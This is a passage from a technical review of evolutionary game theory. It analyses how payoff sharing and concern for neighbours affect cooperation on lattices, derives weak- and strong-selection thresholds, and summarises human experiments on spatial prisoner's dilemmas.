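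The same check casts some doubt on the explanation based on cluster shape. Random networks have few short loops. In a cluster without loops, n players with four neighbours each have 2n + 2 links to the outside, whatever the cluster's shape, so small clusters can't be more compact than filaments. The prisoner's dilemma still has more cooperators than the snowdrift game at some ratios.

Another possible explanation is the difference in payoffs. In the snowdrift game, a pair earns the same total, 2b − c, whether one or both cooperate, so a second cooperator adds nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator adds b − c to the pair's total, even when its partner already cooperates. This difference does not depend on the shape of the network, but Wu and Yang did not test how much it contributes.

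Wu and Yang also tried to predict their results with an extended pair approximation, which estimates the payoffs of neighbours' neighbours from how often pairs match. It correctly predicts that more sharing leads to more cooperation. But it greatly overestimates the cost at which cooperators die out in the prisoner's dilemma, and it generally predicts too little cooperation in the snowdrift game. It also fails to predict that the prisoner's dilemma has more cooperators at intermediate ratios. Wu and Yang attribute these errors to the clusters that the method leaves out. Part of the error comes from the method's assumption that players update one at a time, since its predictions are closer to simulations in which they do.

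### Caring about neighbours without receiving anything

Players can also take their neighbours' payoffs into account without receiving any of them. In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, Szabó and Szolnoki (2011) studied players who give a weight of 1 − Q to their own payoff and Q to what their neighbours earn from playing with them. One player at a time compares the weighted sums it would get from each strategy if its neighbours kept theirs, rather than copying a neighbour. It usually switches if that would increase the sum, but random noise occasionally makes it choose the worse option.

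In the donation game, cooperating with a neighbour costs the player c and gives the neighbour b. It improves the weighted sum if Qb is greater than (1 − Q)c, or equivalently if

c/b < Q/(1 − Q).

With Q = 1/3, players cooperate at any cost up to half the benefit. With Q = 1/2, which Szabó and Szolnoki call fraternal, they cooperate whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A player's best choice doesn't depend on what the neighbours do, so these limits would be the same in a well-mixed population. The lattice matters in other games, where the best choice does depend on the neighbours. In some of these, players who care only about others all end up defecting, an outcome Szabó and Szolnoki call the "lovers' dilemma".

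Q and α are not interchangeable, because α is divided among four neighbours. A player with α = 0.4 keeps 0.6 of its own total and receives 0.1 of each neighbour's. In each game, a player with Q = 0.4 weights its own payoff by 0.6 and its neighbour's by 0.4.

If the weighted sum determines only what players choose, caring about others can leave them badly off. In *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013) let players switch between fraternal and egoist attitudes as well as between cooperation and defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, fraternal cooperators and egoist defectors can settle into a checkerboard pattern. With b = 3 and c = 1, each defector earns 12 and each cooperator loses 4. The cooperator still has no reason to switch, because a fraternal player values each game at half the joint payoff, which gives it a total of +4. Fraternal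 players persist in this model because they decide whether to change based on their satisfaction rather than their earnings.

### Can concern for others evolve?

Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested whether concern for others can evolve when only a player's own payoff affects its reproduction. Each player inherits a "friendliness" between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to its partners' payoffs when choosing a strategy. In the main example, players occupy 60 per cent of the sites on a 30-by-30 grid and play with anyone on the eight surrounding sites. An average of 5 per cent of players die each round, and the survivors' offspring replace them. At the start, everyone defects and nobody is friendly. Mutations usually make offspring less friendly than their parents, unless the parents' friendliness is already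 low.

Players remained selfish when offspring settled on random empty sites, but after a while friendliness and cooperation suddenly spread when offspring settled on the empty site closest to their parent.

Grund and colleagues attribute the sudden change to players who cooperate only if enough of their neighbours did so in the previous round. In the main example, these players have a friendliness between 0.05 and 0.48, and those above 0.48 always cooperate. A single player who always cooperates can therefore get a moderately friendly neighbourhood to cooperate within a few rounds.

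This chain reaction could not happen in the donation game. In Grund and colleagues' simulations, defecting gains a player only 0.1 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector, so a moderately friendly player has reason to wait for others to cooperate. In the donation game, defecting always saves c and both limits on friendliness equal c/(b + c), so a player either always cooperates or always defects. The results therefore don't give a threshold for c/b.

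The model also depends on kinship more than its authors suggest. Offspring inherit friendliness and settle next to their parents, so friendly players have friendly relatives around them, as in Hamilton's viscous populations. Parents from the whole grid compete to replace those who die, and 40 per cent of the sites are empty. If a player helps its neighbours have more offspring, those offspring mostly replace strangers' offspring. Local competition, which cancels the benefit of helping relatives in Taylor's models, is therefore much weaker here.

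Evolving attitudes differ from evolving strategies in another way. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* argues that a strategy only describes behaviour, whereas a preference also guides behaviour in situations an individual has never met. When a new type appears in the population, individuals may start to act differently even though their preferences haven't changed.

In *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas*, Wang and Szolnoki (2024) had self-regarding and other-regarding players compete in a public goods game on a 300-by-300 grid. Other-regarding players give a weight of 1 − u to their own payoff and u to the average payoff of their four neighbours, the same formula Wu and Yang use for sharing. An other-regarding player deciding whether to copy a neighbour applies this formula to both itself and that neighbour. If everyone used the same weights,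 the population would behave as if players actually shared payoffs, because copying depends only on the weighted sums they compare. Caring about neighbours' payoffs has different effects from sharing them when some players care about others and some do not.

Players in this model copy a neighbour's attitude together with its strategy. A larger u allowed cooperators to take over at a lower productivity (the factor by which the group multiplies contributions). Even with u = 1, when other-regarding players ignore their own payoffs, other-regarding cooperators could displace self-regarding ones whose contributions were somewhat more productive, while other-regarding defectors always died out. Raising the productivity of self-regarding cooperators could increase defection, because they then replaced other-regarding cooperators, who were better at holding defectors back.

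However, this model protects concern for others in a way that Grund and colleagues' model does not. An other-regarding player judges a neighbour's attitude by how well that neighbour's own neighbours do, so it can earn very little without becoming more likely to give up its concern for others.

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) also studies concern for others, but without a lattice. It analyses a single prisoner's dilemma between two players who care about their joint payoff, and finds that they are more likely to cooperate when mutual cooperation pays more. It cites a 2016 experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which raising this payoff from 3 to 6 increased cooperation from 23 to 60 per cent. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that people care about joint payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator always paid 7, so the gain from defecting fell from 4 to 1, which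 might also sway people who care only about their own payoff.

### Is α a measure of relatedness?

Wu and Yang describe α as the degree of relatedness between neighbours and mention genetic closeness as one reason for including it. But α is a fixed rule about payoffs, not a measure of common descent. Players start with random strategies, so the genetic relatedness ρ of neighbours is zero at first, whatever α is. A model of relatives who also share food would need both ρ and α, and calling both "relatedness" could lead someone to count the same advantage twice.

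α does resemble the relatedness in Maynard Smith's method, which adds ρ times the partner's payoff to a player's own. To compare them, divide the weight of one neighbour's total, α/4, by the weight of the player's own, 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the result is 1/4, which is the relatedness of half-siblings, not full siblings. At α = 0.8, a neighbour's total counts as much as the player's own, as it would between clones. Above 0.8 it counts for more, which has no equivalent among relatives, and at α = 1 players give away everything they earn and live entirely on what their neighbours give them.

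Wu and Yang offer two other interpretations that fit the model better. One is that neighbours are stakeholders in one another's success, as in the economic theory of a firm's stakeholders. The other is that an organiser collects a fraction α of every player's payoff and divides it among that player's neighbours, much like a local tax. They suggest that a computer could be the organiser in experiments with people. Sharing would have to be compulsory, as it is in the simulations, because a player with a positive total would gain by keeping all of it while still receiving a share of its neighbours' payoffs.

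## Calculating what sharing and space each contribute

In the simulations by Wu and Yang, cooperators die out above a c/b of 0.09 if nobody shares and above 0.32 if everyone shares 40 per cent. Sharing could raise the limit in two ways. It gives each player a direct reason to cooperate, which would work even in a well-mixed population, and it may strengthen clusters on the grid. Wu and Yang did not run their model in a well-mixed population, so their results can't separate the two effects. The calculations below separate them by applying published methods to Wu and Yang's sharing rule. They suggest that the direct incentive accounts for about three quarters of the rise from 0.09 to 0.32.

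### Sharing among strangers

Suppose that in every round each player meets k partners from a large population at random, plays with all of them and shares payoffs with them as neighbours do on the lattice. A player who cooperates pays kc, but its partners absorb a fraction α of this loss, which leaves it with (1 − α)kc. Each partner receives b and hands back αb/k, so the player gets αb back in total. Whatever the others do, cooperating changes its final payoff by

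αb − (1 − α)kc.

This is positive if

b/c > k(1 − α)/α.

With four partners, b/c must exceed 16 when α is 0.2, 6 when it is 0.4, 2.67 when it is 0.6, 2 when it is 2/3 and 1 when it is 0.8. More partners make cooperation harder, because the cost grows with k while the amount that comes back stays at αb.

This threshold does not depend on weak selection. Under Wu and Yang's copying rule, a player copies a higher earner with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. If players compare themselves with random members of the population, the net flow from defection to cooperation is proportional to the average difference in payoffs between cooperators and defectors, however large that difference is.

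When r = 1, the benefit is twice the cost, so above α = 2/3 the game is no longer a dilemma for the individual, and cooperators would take over even without a lattice. This threshold is close to the one in Wu and Yang's simulations, where cooperators take over at every r up to 1 once α exceeds 0.7.

Above α = 0.8, players gain even from acts that cost more than the benefit they create. For example, with α = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 1.2, a player who helps four partners bears 0.48 of the total cost of 4.8 and gets back 0.9. Its partners bear the other 4.32.

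### Adding a lattice under weak selection

With death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than a player two random steps away. Allen and colleagues derive this condition for payoffs of any kind, so it also works for shared payoffs. A fraction 1 − α of what a player ends up with comes from its own games, and a fraction α comes from its neighbours' games. In terms of the meeting times t_n of random walks, the condition becomes

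(1 − α)[−c t₂ + b(t₃ − t₁)] + α[−c(t₃ − t₁) + b(t₄ − t₂)] > 0.

The first bracket is the condition without sharing. The second is the same comparison for the neighbours' games, which are one step further away.

Only t₄ is new. By Allen and colleagues' recurrence, each extra step changes the meeting time by −1, plus N times the chance that the walk so far has ended where it began. A three-step walk on the four-neighbour grid can't end where it began, so t₄ is t₃ − 1. This makes t₄ − t₂ equal to N/k − 2, the same as t₃ − t₁, and the condition simplifies to

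b/c > (1 − α) × k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) + α.

The fraction is the threshold without sharing. On a large lattice it equals k, and the condition becomes

b/c > k(1 − α) + α,

which is 4 − 3α for four neighbours. If players share half of their payoffs, b/c must exceed 2.5 on a large grid and 2.63 on a 10-by-10 grid.

The formula needs a correction on the eight-neighbour grid, because a three-step walk around one of the grid's triangles can end where it began. With half of payoffs shared, the correction lowers the threshold for b/c from 4.5 to 3.79. Without sharing, the triangles don't affect the threshold.

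Under pairwise imitation, a cooperator's rival is its immediate neighbour, so the condition is

(1 − α)[−c t₁ + b(t₂ − t₁)] + α[−c(t₂ − t₁) + b(t₃ − t₂)] > 0.

Inserting the meeting times gives b(αN/k − 1) > c[(1 − α)N − 1]. On a large lattice this becomes b/c > k(1 − α)/α, the same threshold as among strangers, so the lattice adds nothing. With 100 players and α = 0.4, the threshold is 6.56, compared with 6 on a large lattice.

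McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, prove that weak selection under pairwise imitation never favours cooperators on a graph where all positions are alike. Their proof assumes that a cooperator bears the whole cost of a good and that only its neighbours benefit, so it does not apply to sharing, where neighbours bear part of the cost and return part of the benefit.

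If players share half of their payoffs, pairwise imitation has the same threshold as death–birth updating without sharing. Each player then has the average of its own total and its neighbours' mean total. When a player compares itself with a random neighbour, the totals one step away cancel on average, which leaves a comparison between players two steps apart.

### When the lattice gets in the way

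With four neighbours and death–birth updating, the lattice lowers the b/c that cooperators need if α is below 2/3 and raises it if α is above 2/3. For example, at α = 0.8, b/c must exceed 1.6 on a large lattice but only 1 among strangers.

We can see why by adding up each player's gains and losses when one player cooperates with its four neighbours. The table gives two examples, both with c = 1.

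| Effect of cooperating on | α = 0.2, b = 5 | α = 0.8, b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | −2.2 | +0.24 |
| Its four neighbours together | +15.2 | −2.16 |
| Players two steps away together | +3 | +3.12 |
| Weighted total, death–birth | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| Weighted total, pairwise imitation | −2.2 | +0.24 |

Each player's weight comes from comparing its relatedness to the cooperator with its rivals' relatedness to the cooperator. Under death–birth updating on a large grid, a gain to a neighbour has a quarter of the weight of a gain to the cooperator, and a gain to a player two steps away has no weight. Under pairwise imitation, only the cooperator's own gain counts.

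When α is 0.2, a cooperator sacrifices some of its own payoff to help its neighbours, and this help matters because of the lattice. When α is 0.8, the cooperator gains but its neighbours lose overall, because they absorb most of the cost and pass on most of the benefit. Much of that benefit goes to players two steps away, who are the cooperator's rivals. The neighbours' loss would not matter among strangers.

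This obstacle is not always bad for the population. Heavy sharing among strangers can favour acts that cost more than the benefit they create, but death–birth updating on a large lattice never does, because 4 − 3α never falls below 1.

### Borders under strong selection

Weak-selection results are of little use for understanding Wu and Yang's simulations, in which payoffs strongly affect copying. Comparing the final payoffs of adjacent players along a border is more useful. For example, a cooperator at the corner of a large square cluster has a total of 2b − 4c before sharing. Its two cooperating neighbours have 3b − 4c each, and its two defecting neighbours have b each. The corner cooperator keeps 1 − α of its own total and receives α/4 of each neighbour's, so its final payoff is 2b − (4 − 2α)c. The table shows the same calculation for other places on a border.

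| Place | Cooperator's final payoff | Adjacent defector's final payoff | Cooperator is ahead if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight front | (3 − α/4)b − (4 − α)c | (1 + α/4)b − αc | (2 − α/2)/(4 − 2α) |
| Corner | 2b − (4 − 2α)c | (1 − α/4)b − αc | (1 + α/4)/(4 − 3α) |
| Diagonal front | (2 + α)b − (4 − 2α)c | (2 − α)b − 2αc | α/(2(1 − α)) |
| Step in a straight front | (2 + α/2)b − (4 − 2α)c | (2 − α/2)b − 2αc | α/(4(1 − α)) |

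Sharing helps least where cooperators were already strong. Raising α from 0 to 0.6 lifts the limit on a straight front only from 0.50 to 0.61. The limit rises from 0.25 to 0.52 at a corner and from 0 to 0.75 on a diagonal front. At a step it rises from 0 to 0.38 and is always the same as among strangers. Random copying keeps producing corners, steps and diagonals, so sharing strengthens cooperators at the irregularities where they are most vulnerable.

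If α is 0.5 or less, a lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns more than they do, whatever the cost of cooperating. If α is between 0.5 and 0.8, it earns less than they do when c/b is below (2α − 1)/(4 − 5α). This limit is 0.2 at α = 0.6 and 0.5 at α = 2/3, so when α is above 2/3, a lone defector earns less at every r up to 1.

Two adjacent defectors each do better than a lone defector. With α = 0.7, b = 2 and c = 1, each ends up with 3.9, while the cooperators next to them have at most 3.75. So cooperators can't win completely in the simulations only because of their advantage over lone defectors. At these values, cooperators are also ahead at all four places in the table.

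### Comparison with the simulations

The next table gives the highest c/b for each calculation next to the limits that Wu and Yang found.

| α | Among strangers | Large lattice, death–birth, weak selection | Corner | Straight front | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.61 | above 0.5 |
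| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | not reported |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 | full cooperation up to at least 0.5 |

Between α = 0 and α = 0.4, the simulated limit rises by 0.22 and the limit among strangers by 0.17, so about three quarters of the rise can be attributed to the direct incentive. Cooperation survives up to a c/b of 0.09 with the lattice alone and 0.17 with 40 per cent sharing alone, a total of 0.26. With both, the simulated limit is 0.32, about 0.06 higher. Diagonal fronts may account for some of this difference, since sharing 40 per cent raises the limit there from 0 to 0.33, twice as much as it does among strangers.

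At α = 0.6, many players still cooperate at a c/b of 0.5, although cooperating among strangers is a disadvantage above 0.38. The lattice therefore raises the c/b at which cooperation can survive by at least 0.12. At a c/b of 0.5, cooperators do better than defectors along straight and diagonal borders and slightly better at corners, but worse at a step in the border.

Wu and Yang's players use pairwise imitation, so the death–birth column does not explain the simulations. Its values start far too high and rise too slowly. The column for strangers is the weak-selection calculation that matches this rule, but it is too low because it leaves out the clusters that strong selection favours. None of these calculations predicts the simulated threshold, which also depends on how often each kind of border occurs. The split between sharing and space would probably be different under another copying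 rule, since Hauert and Szabó's rule gives a much lower limit without sharing.

The lattice matters most at costs where cooperating doesn't benefit the individual. When players share half of their payoffs and c/b is 0.39, about 56 per cent of them cooperate on the lattice, whereas cooperators would die out among strangers.

The snowdrift game gives the opposite result. With half of payoffs shared and Wu and Yang's ratio for this game, r = c/(2b − c), set to 0.65, their grid has 55 per cent cooperators. For strangers with four partners each and the same sharing, the method used above predicts that cooperating and defecting give equal payoffs when the proportion of cooperators is 1 − 0.6r, which is 61 per cent at this ratio. Sharing alone is therefore enough to explain the high level of cooperation, and the grid slightly reduces it.

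### Games between relatives

Taylor and Nowak add ρ times the partner's payoff to a player's own, as in Maynard Smith's method, but then divide the sum by 1 + ρ, which keeps the pair's total unchanged. In effect, each player gives its partner a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of what it earned in that game, or a third when ρ is 1/2. The condition for cooperation is still Hamilton's rule.

Sharing with one's partner supports cooperation much more than sharing with all one's neighbours. If each player gives a fraction α of every game's payoff to the partner in that game, a player gains by cooperating when c/b is below α/(1 − α). Under Wu and Yang's rule, players share with all their neighbours, so only a quarter of what a partner shares returns to the player who helped it, and the limit is a quarter as high. At α = 0.2, the limits are 0.25 and 0.06.

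Taylor and Nowak treat kinship and networks separately, but their two methods are easy to combine for the donation game. Sharing within pairs leaves a donation game with a cost proportional to c − ρb and a benefit proportional to b − ρc. Putting these into the death–birth rule for a large lattice gives

b/c > (k + ρ)/(1 + kρ).

With four neighbours and ρ = 1/2, the threshold is 1.5, compared with 2 for sharing alone and 4 for the lattice alone. If players hand over the same third of their payoffs to all neighbours, as in Wu and Yang's model, the threshold is 3.

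In this formula, ρ must be a player's stake in its partner's payoff, not the genetic relatedness that local copying produces. The rule for the lattice already accounts for the resemblance between neighbours, so using their relatedness as ρ would count it twice. On a 24-by-24 grid, where neighbours have a genetic relatedness of about 0.55, this would give a threshold of 1.4, but the true threshold without sharing is 4.

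These conversions rely on the structure of the donation game, in which the gain from defecting is always c. In other prisoner's dilemmas, Taylor and Nowak find that relatives can end up in a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or that whichever strategy is common can resist the other. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory*, by contrast, defends a wider use of Hamilton's rule by showing that any symmetric game can be rewritten with separate costs and benefits, but these then depend on how common each strategy is.

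Szabó and Szolnoki point out that their model of concern for others gives the same payoff table as Taylor and Nowak's. A weight of Q on the partner's payoff corresponds to ρ = Q/(1 − Q). But their players use the table to choose a strategy, while in Taylor and Nowak's model it determines who reproduces.

### Comparing oneself with neighbours

*Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published result to the death–birth formula. In its model, a player's fitness depends on its own payoff plus λ times its neighbours' average payoff. A positive λ means players identify with successful neighbours, and a negative λ means a neighbour's success counts against them. Because this sum determines whom others copy, a positive λ has the same effect under weak selection as sharing a fraction α, with λ = α/(1 −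 α).

On a large lattice without triangles, their general formula then gives a threshold of (k + λ)/(1 + λ), which equals k(1 − α) + α. With four neighbours, b/c must exceed 3 if λ is 0.5 and 7 if it is −0.5. As λ approaches −1, the threshold grows without limit.

Xiong and colleagues also let λ differ between players. On networks where everyone has four neighbours, more variation generally made cooperation harder. On networks with hubs, variation helped or hurt depending on how the λ values were distributed, and one hub with a high λ could noticeably lower the threshold.

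Xiong and colleagues then searched for the set of λ values that favours cooperation most. For 50 players with four neighbours each, the search lowered the threshold from 4.57 to 0, using extreme values with a mean of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 340. If everyone had the same positive λ, the threshold on a large lattice could not fall below 1. Below 1, selection can favour help that costs the helper more than it benefits the recipient, so these arrangements are not necessarily good for the population. Xiong and colleagues also warn that a lower threshold doesn't imply higher welfare, but their reason is that the model leaves out the costs of comparing oneself with others.

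Concern for others works differently if it guides players' decisions but adds nothing to their payoffs. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, study players who give a weight of δ to their opponent's payoff and 1 − δ to their own, but reproduce according to their own payoff alone. All players know each other's δ. Cooperation can evolve even in a well-mixed population, because some players cooperate only with those who care enough about others to cooperate in return.

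This could not happen in the donation game, where every player would either always cooperate or always defect, as in Grund and colleagues' model. A player who cares enough to cooperate then loses c without getting any more help in return, whereas real sharing would bring back part of the benefit.

### Who receives the benefit

Sharing lowers the b/c threshold for cooperation only if the sharing is local. McAvoy and colleagues consider cooperators who put a fraction θ of the benefit into a pool for the whole population and give the rest to their neighbours. This multiplies the threshold by 1/(1 − θ). On a large four-neighbour lattice with death–birth updating, pooling half of the benefit would double the threshold from 4 to 8. If neighbours instead share half of all their payoffs with one another, the threshold falls to 2.5.

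The two schemes differ in what players share as well as with whom, because the pool takes part of the benefit but none of the cost. Taxing all payoffs at the same rate and dividing the revenue equally among the whole population would leave the threshold at 4, because everyone would receive the same amount and all differences in payoffs would shrink by the same proportion.

A pool can still reduce inequality. In one of McAvoy and colleagues' examples, a star with 100 players, every cooperator gives up 1 and divides a benefit of 2 among its neighbours. When everyone cooperates, the 99 players at the edge have negative payoffs unless at least about half of the benefit goes into the pool.

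Choosing whom to help has little effect on a regular lattice. In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) let each cooperator pay c to give b to selected neighbours instead of all of them. Every neighbour on a lattice is in an equivalent position, so with death–birth updating the threshold on a large four-neighbour grid is 4 whether cooperators help one neighbour or all four.

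On networks with hubs, the threshold depends on how many neighbours each cooperator helps, and which ones. In Meng and colleagues' calculations for a 20-player network, thresholds tended to be lowest when each cooperator helped only one neighbour, even a random one, and highest when it helped all of them. Hubs give up especially much when they help everyone, so their neighbours are less likely to copy them. The best arrangement was usually for players with few neighbours to help hubs and for the largest hubs to help players with few neighbours. Hubs that cooperate then earn enough for others to copy them, and they give less help to other hubs that defect.

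## Experiments with people on lattices and networks

The thresholds from mathematics and simulation all depend on an assumed rule for how players copy one another. Experiments can test whether people follow such a rule and whether they cooperate more when their neighbours stay the same. In three experiments on square grids, cooperation declined to a low level, and fixed neighbours made little or no lasting difference. On rings where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation stayed stable with fixed neighbours but declined when the experimenters reshuffled them.

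### Groups of sixteen

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 biology students at three German universities. The students played in groups of 16 on a virtual 4-by-4 grid with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups, neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random position after each round. The students knew which version they were playing.

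In each round, players chose one action to use with all four neighbours, then saw what the neighbours had done and earned. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. This is a donation game with b = 30 and c = 10 cents, with 10 cents added to every payoff, so c/b is one third.

In the first round, 70.0 per cent of players cooperated in the groups with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent in the reshuffled groups. Cooperation then declined in both, with no significant difference between them.

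In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) compared the versions with fixed and changing neighbours in more detail. Median earnings were 15.4 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.0 euros with changing ones, and players responded to their neighbours' moves in much the same way. Only 11 of the 400 students always defected, and none always cooperated.

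However, theory does not predict a difference at these payoffs. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact threshold above which death–birth updating favours cooperation is b/c = 7, and here b/c was 3.

### Larger grids in Madrid and Zaragoza

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, came closer to Nowak and May's simulations. They put 169 students in Madrid on a 13-by-13 grid, where each student had eight neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 cents from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10, but neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour. As *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* points out, a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating, which makes this game more favourable to cooperation than a strict prisoner's dilemma.

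In Nowak and May's units, T is 1.43, low enough for clusters of cooperators to grow if everyone copies the highest earner. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on the same grid, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting arrangement, but the students' cooperation ended at neither level.

| Stage | Neighbours | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later |
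|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fixed | 47 | Above 50% | Roughly 20%, after about 25 rounds |
| Second | Reshuffled every round | 60 | About 20% | About 20% |
| Third | Fixed | 58 | 32% | Roughly 20% |

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran a much larger experiment from Zaragoza with the same relative payoffs. They placed 625 people on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and another 604 on an irregular network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60 to 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent, following almost the same curve on both networks. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours for another 59 rounds, cooperation started at the low level it had already reached.

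In both Spanish experiments, the same people played with fixed neighbours first and reshuffled neighbours afterwards. The low cooperation at the start of the reshuffled stage could therefore be partly due to experience from the first stage. The German experiment avoids this problem because it used new players for each version.

### How people chose their moves

In the German experiment, about 75 per cent of moves matched the previous move of the highest earner nearby, but this does not necessarily mean that players were copying their most successful neighbour. Defection was almost always the most profitable strategy in the neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating.

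To allow for matches that arise by chance, researchers moved each player's sequence of choices to a random place on the grid and counted how often the choices matched those of the highest earner in the neighbourhood. In Madrid, real players matched no more often than these scrambled ones, and nobody said in the questionnaire that they had copied their best neighbour. In the German data, Grujić and colleagues found slightly more imitation than chance would produce.

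Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared the three experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) and found a different pattern in all of them. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected did not respond this way, and if anything cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The researchers call this "moody conditional cooperation" because a player's response depends on their own last move as well as their neighbours'.

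In the first stage in Madrid, the researchers classified 125 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators. Another 41 always or mostly defected, and 3 always or mostly cooperated.

People also changed their moves when no neighbour had made a different move to copy. In the German groups with fixed neighbours, cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as random exploration, similar to mutation in evolutionary models. Some of the switches to defection were probably deliberate, since a player with four cooperating neighbours earns 1.20 euros by cooperating and 1.60 by defecting.

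Whether people pay attention to their neighbours' earnings is less clear. In Zaragoza, the largest difference in earnings that players could see did not predict their next move. But *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports that in 50-round games on 4-by-4 grids, players who saw their neighbours' earnings imitated more successful neighbours, especially when the difference in earnings was large. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) proposes another explanation for the Zaragoza data, in which players balance self-interest against conformity to a norm.

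### Why clusters did not grow

Clusters of cooperators grow in the simulations because defectors beside them copy higher earners. Moody conditional cooperation removes this step. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, used a formula fitted to the Madrid data. If a share x of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round, a conditional cooperator now cooperates with probability

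0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating, and 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting.

When each player has eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors has five cooperating neighbours and switches to defection with probability 0.23. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and switches to cooperation with probability 0.11. A defector far from any cooperator switches with probability 0.15, so living next to a cluster of cooperators makes a defector slightly less likely to start cooperating.

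If everyone followed this formula and cooperators were spread evenly, the switches in both directions would balance at 21 per cent cooperation, close to the level in Madrid. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players, including some who nearly always cooperated or defected, on a grid, on two kinds of irregular network and in a well-mixed population. The average level of cooperation was the same in all four. The network mainly affected how earnings were distributed among players.

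Exploration breaks up clusters from the inside. At the rate in the German experiment, a cooperator whose neighbours all keep cooperating has only a 37 per cent chance of cooperating for three more rounds. Cooperators were also rarely surrounded by other cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues counted 45 cases of a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours, compared with 1,400 of a defector with four defecting neighbours.

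Grujić and colleagues simulated the effect of exploration using the German payoffs. When players always copied the best neighbour, clusters of cooperators formed and expanded on a large enough grid with fixed neighbours, but cooperation died out with changing neighbours. When they added the amount of exploration they had measured, this difference disappeared, even on larger grids.

The 2014 comparison concludes that clusters form only if imitation is completely consistent. This is too strong in general, because cooperators in Hauert and Szabó's simulations survive with noisy copying when c/b is below about 0.021. But c/b in the German experiment was about sixteen times that limit, so their model would not predict lasting cooperation there either.

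An online experiment suggests that cooperation doesn't spread far even when some players always contribute everything. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people play a public goods game for ten rounds, with five neighbours each. Average contributions did not differ significantly between five networks, which ranged from separate groups of six to a random network. Suri and Watts then added artificial players. Those who always contributed everything raised contributions only among their direct neighbours, and those who always contributed nothing lowered contributions just as readily.

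### Stable cooperation on rings

The formula fitted to the Madrid data contains no payoffs, so it cannot predict how people would behave if cooperating cost less or brought a larger benefit. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues thought that earlier experiments might have failed because the benefit was too low for the number of neighbours. They reported two experiments designed around the rule b/c > k. Players sat on a ring, with the same number of neighbours on each side, and saw what each neighbour did and earned.

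The first experiment used 109 Yale students in groups of about eight. Each player had two neighbours, b/c was 6 and the game lasted 50 rounds. Cooperation was high and did not decline significantly when positions were fixed. It declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than with fixed positions.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 1,163 people online and had them play for 15 rounds in groups of about 24. They ran four sessions of each of the nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Three combinations satisfied the rule: two neighbours with a b/c of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with a b/c of 6.

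In those three combinations taken together, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game, while it kept falling in the other six. Where b/c equalled k, players cooperated significantly less in the final round than where b/c exceeded k. Cooperation also fell when the researchers reshuffled players in the three favourable combinations.

Cooperators clustered on the ring only when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was greater than the number of neighbours, k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the other games, but not in this one. These differences remained after controlling statistically for b/c, so a higher benefit alone does not explain them.

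Exploration also depended on the game, which is evidence against treating it as a fixed human error rate. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1 per cent of the time when it didn't. Rand and colleagues calculate that with 5.1 per cent exploration, b/c must exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. All three favourable combinations meet these stricter conditions.

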